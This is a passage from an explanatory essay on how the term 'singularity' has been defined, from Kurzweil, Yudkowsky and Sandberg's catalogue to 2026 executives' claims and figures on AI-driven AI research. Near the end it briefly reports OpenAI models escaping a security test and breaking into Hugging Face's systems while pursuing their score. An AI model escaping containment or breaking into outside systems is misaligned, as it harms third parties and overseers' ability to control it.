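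Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *ai progress is about to speed up* attributed most of the gains in the two years after GPT-4's release in March 2023 to better algorithms and data, since nearly all the leading models of that period used about as much computation as GPT-4 or less. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of about three each year from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is a factor of 16 to 60 a year, though this measures the fall in the computation needed to match a level that another developer has already reached. By comparison, hardware that doubles every sixteen months improves by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

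Hardware still matters. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and some algorithms help only when there is plenty of it. One example is the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments comparing it with an older design, the LSTM. Switching to the Transformer had the same effect as using six times as much computation when training took about 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as much when it took 10¹⁷.

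The best defence of Kurzweil's date is that algorithms are improving as well as hardware. If hardware improves 1.7-fold a year and algorithms threefold, together they improve about fivefold a year, and a billionfold gain takes thirteen years. This is almost exactly the pace he needed between the early 2030s and 2045. But he calculated that pace differently, and algorithms would have to keep improving threefold a year for about two more decades. Also, a model that reaches the same level of ability with a third of the computation is not three times as intelligent, so the billionfold figure would no longer measure intelligence as he intended.

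Progress could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that this may happen even without much larger training runs, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Outsiders find it hard to check how far this has already gone. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, tried to measure it with unusual access to the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations.

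### The 2024 book and later interviews

*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps both dates. The New Republic called it "less a sequel" than a progress report, which is true of the dates but misses some changes in the definition. In 2005 the singularity was a future period of rapid change, and a merger of people with AI was one of the things Kurzweil expected to happen during it. In the introduction to the new book, he writes that people will merge with AI and gain millions of times the computational power that biology gave them, and that "this event is what I mean by the Singularity".

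The multiple has changed too. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes an earlier promise that by 2045 people would multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold". In the 2024 book the figure is "many millions-fold", and Mediafax quotes a *Guardian* interview in which Kurzweil made it a millionfold. The new figure compares an enhanced person with their own biological brain, whereas the 2005 calculation compared a year's hardware with all of humanity, so the two aren't directly comparable. But a millionfold gain takes ten fewer doublings than a billionfold one.

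The lower figure fits the slower pace of hardware. Kurzweil expects that when people first connect their brains to the cloud, in the 2030s, the machine part of their minds will already have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. Growing from thousands to millions takes ten more doublings, or a little over thirteen years at sixteen months each. If the connection comes early in the 2030s, the machine part would reach millions in about 2045. In the introduction, though, he refers readers back to the 2005 book, where the threshold was a billion, rather than presenting the date as the result of a new calculation.

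He also explains the word differently. In 2006 he told Kevin Kelly that the metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon. In 2024 he described the physical singularity as the point at the black hole's centre, and said he used the metaphor because people can't comprehend such a radical change with their present intelligence. The 2005 definition left out this limit on understanding. He still expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to keep up.

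Kurzweil is more open about the possibility of failure than his reputation suggests. He writes that if people can't meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges of the coming decades, "our very survival is in question". Although he treats the outcome as uncertain, he treats the date as settled, telling readers that babies born when the book appeared would be finishing college when the singularity arrived. In September 2026, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, on the Hungarian news site itmania.hu, reported that he still held to both 2029 and 2045.

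## Sorting the meanings, 2007–2013: Yudkowsky's three and Sandberg's nine

By 2007 "the singularity" could mean Vinge's smarter-than-human minds, Kurzweil's period of rapid change, or a vague belief that something enormous was coming. Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". In September 2007 he wrote *Three Major Singularity Schools* for the blog of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a strong one.

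| School and main advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind can predict what a superhuman mind will do, so the future after that is absolutely unpredictable |
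| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement on average, and the process soon leads to superintelligence |

The core claims support one another. If technology speeds up, smarter minds arrive sooner, and those minds would make the future stranger and speed up technology further.

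The strong claims contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If change follows a smooth curve, extending the curve gives a figure for 2099. If there is an event horizon, no one can make the forecast, because it would require predicting what minds smarter than the forecaster's will do. If there is an intelligence explosion, the figure is much too low, because the new minds would work at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

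Kurzweil's dates have this problem. He expects machines to match human intelligence in 2029, and he gets 2045 by extending the growth of computing hardware for another sixteen years. A strict believer in the event horizon would say that nobody can know how much hardware the world will make in 2045. A strict believer in the explosion would expect the curve to bend sharply upward soon after 2029, which makes 2045 too late. These two would also disagree with each other, because the second believer's claim that intelligence will keep rising until it nears physical limits is a prediction about the world beyond the horizon.

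The conflict only concerns the time after smarter minds exist. A writer can, without contradiction, use a curve to predict when those minds will arrive and make no predictions about what follows, roughly as Vinge did in 1993.

In the strong claim for his own school, Yudkowsky stated the premise that Good had left out, which is that each improvement must trigger more than one other on average. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 1.01 others, the rounds of improvement keep growing and are about 2.7 times as large after a hundred rounds. The process dies out if each triggers only 0.99 others, after the first improvement has led to about 99 more. Yudkowsky offered no evidence in the post that the number is above 1.

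Yudkowsky left out definitions that came without an argument. The Extropians' FAQ, for example, had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what made this an interesting moment "apart from its definition".

### Sandberg's list

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, instead collected the meanings he found in the literature, including the one that Yudkowsky had dismissed.

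Sandberg wrote the overview for a 2010 conference on artificial general intelligence. *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* (Sandberg 2011) gives the same nine meanings, with the same order and definitions, and changes only a few of the proponents it lists. Max More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted the overview in their 2013 anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, so the later date doesn't mark a new stage in Sandberg's thinking. His institute's website lists the chapter as *Models of Technological Singularity* and dates it 2001, which can't be right, because the overview cites work from 2008. The next chapter in the anthology reprints comments from Hanson's 1998 discussion.

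These are the nine meanings that Sandberg found:

1. Accelerating change. Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it. Computing power that doubles every year would be an example. Sandberg names Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart.
2. Self-improving technology. Better technology makes it quicker to develop still better technology, as when precise machine tools help engineers to make more precise ones. The computer scientist Gary Flake is the proponent here.
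3. Intelligence explosion. Smarter systems improve themselves, in the way Good and Yudkowsky described. A program might rewrite itself to be a better programmer, then do it again.
4. Emergence of superintelligence. This was the Singularity Institute's definition, and a single machine that outthought everybody would satisfy it.
5. Prediction horizon. Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict, an idea Sandberg attributes to Vinge. Parents in such a world might have no idea whether their children will ever need jobs.
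6. Phase transition. Society shifts to a new form of organisation, as single cells once joined to form animals. People might come to depend on a worldwide system as completely as a cell depends on its body. The proponents are the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen.
7. Complexity disaster. Closer connections bring bigger rewards but also more instability, and eventually a crisis after which things must work differently. A bank failure that spread through the whole world economy could be one. Sandberg names the physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West.
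8. Inflexion point. Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the midpoint, where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down. If inventions came faster every year until 2030 and more slowly every year after that, the singularity would be in 2030. This is the Extropians' definition, and Sandberg also attributes it to Modis.
9. Infinite progress. Some quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, as population does in von Foerster's formula. Few people, if any, find this plausible, according to Sandberg. He mentions one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler's theory that a collapsing universe would end in a state of infinite information.

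None of the nine strictly requires artificial intelligence. The intelligence explosion and the emergence of superintelligence require better-than-human minds, but these could belong to people with brain implants. The other seven could happen without any superhuman mind. Even a prediction horizon could come from ordinary markets. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand adjust to each other in turn. For some settings, prices become chaotic and small forecast errors grow exponentially. If errors double every month, a forecaster whose figures are off by 1% is off by more than 100% after seven months. Measurements ten times as accurate would delay this by only three or four months.

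Acceleration isn't always necessary either. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, machine intelligence improves by the same amount every year while human intelligence doesn't change, so machines eventually pass people. The change may look sudden because people are more sensitive to differences between human minds than to differences between much simpler ones.

### Kremer's population model

Most of Sandberg's overview is about growth, and many of his models come from economics and demography. The clearest gives an economic explanation for von Foerster's formula. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested this model on population estimates going back a million years.

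The model has two parts. One is the old idea of Thomas Malthus that population rises until income per person falls back to a fixed level. Let A be the level of technology and p the number of people, and suppose that the amount of land never changes. Total output is

Y = A·p^α

where α is below 1, because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A·p^(α−1). If population always adjusts to keep this at a fixed level ȳ, then

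p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, the exponent is 3, and a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.

The other part concerns where technology comes from. Kremer assumed that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. An invention also costs the same however many people go on to use it. So twice as many people should improve technology at twice the percentage rate:

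A′/A = g·p

where g is the research productivity of one person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology in percentage terms, and putting the two parts together gives

p′ = [g/(1−α)]·p²

This is the earlier growth family with φ equal to 2, so growth is hyperbolic.

Kremer compared population growth rates with population size in 37 periods, starting in 1,000,000 BC. On the best-fitting straight line, the annual growth rate rose by 0.524 percentage points for every additional billion people. The line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model requires.

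| Year | Population (billions) | Actual annual growth to the next estimate | Growth on Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 0.27 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1700 | 0.61 | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1.63 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

That is a good fit for such a simple model, though the table leaves out some centuries without growth. Population stood still during the Mongol invasions and shrank in the century of the Black Death. If population had followed the line from its level in 1700, 1800 or 1900, it would have become infinite between 2012 and 2017.

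A curve that fits might still have the wrong explanation, so Kremer considered whether technology had sped up by itself, with population merely following. To produce the same history, technology would have to grow in proportion to roughly the fourth power of its level, so that doubling the level would make its percentage growth rate eight times as high. Technology did not speed up like that after the Second World War. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another and found that those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had made faster technological progress.

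### An infinity as a change of regime

Sandberg defends the use of formulas that reach infinity. He quotes a paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities don't exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". He argues that a model's plausibility depends much more on how well it fits the past and present than on whether it breaks down at some future date.

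Kremer's model is a good example because he could identify the change of regime. The formula was right for most of history but useless as a forecast for 2017. The simple version assumes that population adjusts instantly to new technology, but people can only have children so fast. As technology speeds up, population falls behind, so income per person rises. When people become rich enough, they choose to have fewer children, and the same process that had been driving population towards infinity then slows its growth.

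Kremer's work also suggests how explosive growth could return. In a more general version of his model, he made the growth of technology depend separately on the number of people and on the technology they already have. Using round figures for modern growth, he estimated exponents of 6/5 for people and 2/5 for technology. With a fixed number of people, φ is only 0.4, and technology's percentage growth rate keeps falling. But if the number of researchers rose in proportion to technology, as it might if they were cheap machines, the exponents would add up to 1.6 and growth would be hyperbolic again. These estimates are very rough, but they are consistent with Sandberg's conclusion that growth would become extremely rapid if "mental capital" could be copied cheaply. Solomonoff's model relies on the same mechanism.

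People still reject fast growth because infinity is impossible. A second post from Princeton CITP argues that because the growth rate of machine intelligence won't become infinite, growth can't be faster than exponential. This doesn't follow, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which praises Sandberg's survey, explains why. A hyperbola climbs so steeply near the end that it might fit the growth for only a short time but across a huge range of abilities.

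The same paper argues that the time needed for one round of improvement is crucial. In the earlier example, each machine is 10% more able and 10% faster than the last, so infinitely many designs fit into eleven years. If no design can take less than a day, however clever the designer, because somebody has to run tests, the machines reach this limit after 62 designs. They are then nearly 370 times as able as the first one, and the original formula would have predicted infinite ability eleven days later. Instead, ability grows exponentially from then on, by 10% a day, so it doubles about every week but never becomes infinite.

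This defence has a drawback, because whether a formula has a finite-time singularity depends on how it behaves at indefinitely high values, where its defenders agree that it no longer applies. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that measurements over a limited range therefore can't show whether growth is heading for a singularity.

### Cities and earlier singularities

Sandberg's example from cities has a change of regime built into it. Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and colleagues found in 2007 that larger cities produce more wealth and more inventions per person. If output rises with the power 1.15 of population, say, a city twice as large produces about 2.2 times as much. Part of the output pays for upkeep and the rest for growth:

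X′ = (Y₀/E)·X^β − (R/E)·X

Here X is the size of the city, Y₀ sets how much it produces, R is the upkeep of each unit and E is the amount of resources needed to add a unit. If β is above 1 and resources never run short, a city that produces more than its upkeep reaches infinite size in a finite time.

Bettencourt and his colleagues expected resources to run short first, and the city then to collapse unless a major innovation reset the limits. The larger the city is when a new cycle begins, the sooner the next crisis comes. With β at 1.15, a city that has grown tenfold has about 71% as long to find the next innovation as it had before. This is the most exact form of Sandberg's complexity disaster, and it contains a series of crises that get closer together.

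Hanson's long-run history of the economy also has more than one singularity. He found that world output fits a sequence of three exponential modes, which seem to correspond to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. The growth rate was roughly steady within each mode and jumped between them, so the arrival of farming and of industry would each count as a phase transition. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days, and Hanson thought one could come this century. If he is right that growth is steady between jumps, technology has not been accelerating recently, which would remove Kurzweil's kind of evidence without ruling out a sudden change.

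Some of the other attempts to fit history are much weaker. Gerald Hawkins, for instance, used five data points to derive a formula for "mindsteps", or basic changes in human thought. The formula puts one mindstep in late 2021 and another in 2045, and converges on 2053.

### A catalogue, and what its breadth costs

Ulam, Vinge and Kurzweil each said what they thought would happen, whereas Sandberg's overview catalogues what other people had said. He called the number of meanings "unfortunately large" and hoped to reduce the confusion, but he didn't propose that the nine meanings add up to one concept. His overview is evidence that people use the word for things that have nothing to do with AI, not a broader theory of the singularity.

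Sandberg thought the three main groups in the list were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He traced this grouping to Bostrom's 1998 comment, though the two don't match exactly, because Bostrom's category was superintelligence itself, which could arrive without an explosion. Sandberg added that a singularity might involve one small group or the whole economy, and might take anything from moments to historical ages.

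The word is so broad that almost anything could confirm it. Sandberg's list of meanings includes both an inflexion point and Kurzweil's accelerating change. If technological progress peaks in 2030 and then slows for good, the inflexion point will have occurred, but Kurzweil's prediction will have been wrong. David LePoire fitted S-curves to the history of physics and found a midpoint in 1925, so by the inflexion-point definition, the singularity in physics happened before anyone had used the word.

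Sandberg gives the inflexion point a better defence than its inventors did. There may be only so many useful facts about nature to discover, in which case knowledge would follow an S-curve, X′ = r(K − X)·X, where K is everything knowable. If knowledge grew at 5% a year early on, it would go from a tenth of the total to nine-tenths in 88 years. That is very brief compared with human history, and people on either side of it would live in completely different worlds. This answers Yudkowsky's question about why anyone should care, although the short passage from ignorance to knowledge is more interesting than its exact midpoint, which still doesn't matter much.

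Evidence for one meaning often isn't evidence for another. Sandberg notes that historical data on growth probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. For example, we can learn little from Kremer's million years of population estimates about whether a machine could redesign itself. Sandberg also found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion would happen, although he thought this might be the most important problem in the field.

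### Eden's common core

Eden accepted that accounts of the singularity differ on basic points, but wrote in his 2016 report that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century has three features: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

Ulam's sentence has the first two. Progress is "ever accelerating", and human affairs as people know them "could not continue". It mentions no superintelligence and no minds except human ones. This is awkward for Eden, who traces the modern term to this sentence and calls it the "canonical definition" when he explains discontinuity. He could reply that his claim covers only singularities by mid-century and that Ulam gave no date, but then the canonical definition would not be an example of the thing it defines.

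An earlier version of the core would have covered Ulam's sentence. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) described the singularity as "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilisation. Eden says in a footnote to the 2016 report that their definition omitted superintelligence because they took it to be implied. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad follows the 2012 version and lists its parts as a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. Ulam's sentence more or less meets these conditions, if "technology" counts as a quantity.

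Discontinuity is also missing from at least one account of a singularity. The physicist Eric Chaisson measures the complexity of stars, animals and machines by how much energy flows through each gram, and finds that it has risen since the big bang. He accepts acceleration and expects something beyond human minds, but sees no special break ahead. Eden therefore classes him as a critic. Yet in his abstract on the *Singularity Hypotheses* blog, Chaisson calls the coming change a singularity, "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities".

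So Eden's core describes Vinge's account and Kurzweil's full account reasonably well, but it excludes much of what Sandberg had found. Eden thought that even this core covered two very different stories: one in which AI becomes perhaps the greatest threat to human existence, and another in which people merge with their technology and escape disease and ageing. He blamed this ambiguity for "endless confusion".

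### Narrowing the subject to the intelligence explosion

Other writers dealt with the confusion by choosing one meaning. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. He set both aside and used the word only for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed or intelligence became infinite.

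He also separated the explosion in intelligence from Solomonoff's explosion in speed, since either could happen without the other.

This let Chalmers write the argument out in steps that people could accept or deny one at a time:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, before long.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

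Each step holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. For the first step, he argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. For the third, he needed the premise missing from Good's argument, and he stated it as an explicit thesis that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems.

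By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries, and by "soon" he meant within decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. With such generous limits, his conclusion could come true over several decades of fairly steady work, without the sudden acceleration that "explosion" suggests. His argument is therefore closer to the fourth meaning on Sandberg's list, the emergence of superintelligence, than to the third. In his reply to 26 commentaries, however, he included speed in the definition, calling a singularity a "rapid increase" in intelligence.

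Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the Singularity Institute, narrowed the subject further in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter in the 2012 *Singularity Hypotheses* volume. They examined three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then quite probably follow through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. They pointed to advantages a machine mind would have over a brain, such as the ability to copy itself and edit its own workings. They explicitly did not assume that Moore's law would continue, that technological trends are exponential, or that progress in AI would speed up before machines reached the human level.

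Accelerating change, Ulam's only basis for the idea in 1958, was therefore no longer a premise. Yudkowsky likewise insisted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that his thesis was different from a general speedup of technology or the economy. By then the Singularity Institute had dropped "Singularity" from its name, becoming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.

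## What AI researchers and companies have meant by the word, 2014–2026

Nick Bostrom gave up the word "singularity" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He explained near the start that people had used it in many different senses and that it had acquired utopian, almost religious associations. Most of these senses and associations were irrelevant to his argument, so he chose more exact terms.

He used "superintelligence" for a mind that far outperforms people in practically every field, and "takeoff" for the passage from human-level machines to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He also proposed a formula for its speed:

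rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, a difficulty that Good had left out. Suppose machines supply nearly all the effort, so that optimisation power is proportional to their intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows by only a fixed amount each year. If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth is hyperbolic.

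Many researchers instead used the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a machine that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because he defined it by its effect on society rather than a level of intelligence, it is closest to the phase transition on Sandberg's list.

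### Walsh on getting better at getting smarter

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, observed that the singularity had received more debate outside mainstream AI research than within it. He defined it as the point when people build a machine that can redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds human intelligence many times over. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that this runaway growth would occur.

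He thought one of his strongest arguments was that believers confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to improve that ability. A program may get better at recognising speech without improving the algorithm by which it learns. Deep learning had recently made great advances in speech and vision, but people had made every improvement to deep learning itself. Humans, similarly, find it much easier to get better at a particular task than to get better at learning in general.

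The distinction is sound, and it refutes the argument that a machine's success at chess or speech implies an intelligence explosion. It works less well against Good's argument, which assumes a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of learning algorithms. Walsh's evidence is also out of date, because AI systems now write much of the code that trains their successors and have begun to contribute a few of the ideas.

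Walsh also denied that human intelligence is a special threshold, arguing that it is one region on a spectrum that runs from cockroaches upwards. That seems right about intelligence in general, but the level of a competent AI researcher matters economically because machines that reach it can join the workforce that improves them, as in Solomonoff's model.

He made the smaller point that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the claim that intelligence grows exponentially means little until somebody says how to measure intelligence.

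### Old assumptions under new names

Fisher and Severini argue that forecasters dropped the vocabulary of the singularity but kept its assumptions about history. In their account, people who expect AI to transform society still believe, as Vinge and Kurzweil did, that progress in computer hardware is part of a larger pattern of exponential growth, that the pattern will continue, and that people will barely be able to understand or control the result.

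Fisher and Severini draw their evidence from three writers. Bostrom rejected the extrapolations of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those experts had absorbed the same ideas. Only 31% of those invited replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's organisers ran. Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2021 that technological progress follows an exponential curve. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, distanced himself from the singularity in *The Coming Wave* (2023), but according to Fisher and Severini he portrayed technology as a force with an inevitable fate.

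The criticism of Suleyman is the most convincing. The criticism of Bostrom can be partly tested, because he and Vincent Müller published the survey's results by group. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave even odds of human-level machines by 2040, while the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave even odds by 2050. Enthusiasts probably pulled the combined forecast forward, but only by about ten years.

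A forecaster's best reply is that one can measure a trend and extend it for a short time without any beliefs about the big bang or the destiny of technology. Suppose someone finds that the length of task an AI system can complete has been doubling every few months, and predicts next year's figure. The prediction assumes only that whatever has caused the trend will last another year, and everyone will soon know whether it was right. But predicting that society will be transformed also requires beliefs about how quickly institutions and people adapt, and Fisher and Severini's criticism of that step is reasonable.

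They also cite economists who found that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, when believers in a singularity should expect it to double. But this measures output per researcher, and total progress also depends on how many researchers there are. If productivity halves every 13 years, research effort that grows by 5.5% a year is enough to keep progress exponential. Cheap machine researchers could increase research effort much faster than that, but neither side can tell from historical trends whether they are doing so now.

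### Company leaders who say it has begun

The heads of technology companies took up the word "singularity" while researchers were using other terms. Sam Altman opened his essay of 10 June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity*, by writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started".

In Altman's account, the singularity comes about because existing AI tools help researchers build better ones. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI systems develop their own successors, but conceded that it differs from a system rewriting its own code unaided. He also pointed to profits that pay for more data centres and to robots that may one day build other robots. He treats the singularity as a period and says it "happens bit by bit". Hardly anything breaks down during this period. Whole classes of jobs may disappear, but he says people will adapt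 and will go on loving their families and swimming in lakes.

By "event horizon" in this essay, Altman seems to have meant a point of no return, though he gave no reason why progress couldn't stop. He didn't mean a limit on prediction, since he went on to forecast systems with new insights in 2026 and perhaps useful robots in 2027. He also described progress as "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. But no date on an exponential curve is special, so the curve can't show that a takeoff had just started. Altman was describing accelerating change, much as Kurzweil does, but he expected people and machines to merge more slowly and gave no date for it.

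His forecast for 2026 came true. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity* that in October OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers, written by an AI model, that addressed more than 370 open problems.

Several other executives used the word that year. Elon Musk said in January that people had entered the singularity, and wrote much the same in a post on 22 July. Both statements concern only when the singularity happens. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious in May, when he placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Hassabis described the progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal, so he still places the singularity in the future. Shivam also lists Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, among those who had used the word, but the remark he cites, from March, was about AGI. The Week's *Have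 we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Huang later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

On 25 July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". He again described an exponential curve and said that no single moment had been the tipping point, according to The Indian Express's *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubted that Altman believed this, noting that a month earlier Altman had said AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. That timetable puts the singularity in the future if the word means Good's intelligence explosion. Altman could say it had begun if it means accelerating change, but he could have said so in most years since the industrial revolution.

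Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, gave the most precise date. They told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January 2026, though they admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe's evidence, as Kahn reports it, is commercial. New sign-ups rose 50% in a year, incorporations through its service for founding companies more than doubled, and the median new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's customers had at the same stage. These figures fit the claim that AI lets one person do work that used to take several, but such growth doesn't require a smarter-than-human mind or a future that nobody can foresee.

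### Clark's lecture and its definitions

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest argument on 17 October 2026, in a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. "The singularity is here," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. He described a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries that improve technology and infrastructure, which then make even better AI possible. He expected all of science to speed up in the coming years.

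In Clark's version, the singularity is a period that began in 2026, when AI that speeds up research made progress too fast for people to keep up with. Kahn says Clark credited this idea to Vinge, but Vinge had called very fast progress only a plausible side effect of superhuman minds. A Reuters account of the same lecture, Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), describes the singularity as AI development that outpaces human control. This is a different claim, because people may be unable to keep up with a process that they can still stop.

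Clark's economic scenario is also milder than the word "singularity" suggests. He cited an internal Anthropic model in which, under extreme assumptions, annual US output rises from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is growth of about 9.4% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country, though China grew at about that pace for three decades. At that rate output would double in nearly eight years, compared with a couple of weeks in Hanson's next growth mode.

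Clark announced the singularity before the date he gave for full recursive self-improvement, when an AI system could build its own successor without human help. In May he had put the chance of such a system by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. By October he considered 2027 the most likely year.

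### What the critics asked for

Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained in July that, as far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term. He tried several definitions and argued that none had been met, because people can still switch AI systems off, haven't merged with machines, and can still look ahead. The executives could reply that they mean only accelerating change, but then they would be using a dramatic word for a much weaker claim. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI risk, made the same distinction: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity."

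Much of the argument that month was about control, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The writer James Barrat agreed with Altman that the singularity had arrived and cited the break-in as proof that AI was no longer under human control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, replied that the models had pursued the score they were given, not a goal they had set themselves. Whichever of them is right, the break-in is evidence about how well people can contain AI systems, but it is little evidence about whether those systems can make themselves smarter.

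Bostrom also commented, twelve years after he had dropped the word. He compared the singularity to falling through a black hole's event horizon, which a traveller can cross without noticing. In 1997 he had wanted to reserve "horizon" for the limit on prediction, but now he used it for a point of no return that goes unnoticed. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current models don't keep learning from experience as people do, and he compared working with one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day.

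### How much AI research AI does

By then the companies had begun to publish figures on the loop, which they usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said in September that RSI seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI".

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark wrote with Marina Favaro in June 2026, gives internal company figures and quotes measurements by METR, the independent evaluator. OpenAI published two reports under the main title *Research acceleration*, on 6 September and 18 November. In the first, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

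| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new production code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | More than 80% in May 2026 |
| Average speedup when Claude rewrites code that trains a small model | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
| OpenAI agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours | 23% in March 2026 | 46% in October 2026 |
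| Their success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% in March 2026 | 35% in October 2026 |
| Length of software task a Claude model completes half the time (METR) | About 4 minutes in March 2024 | About 12 hours in early 2026 |

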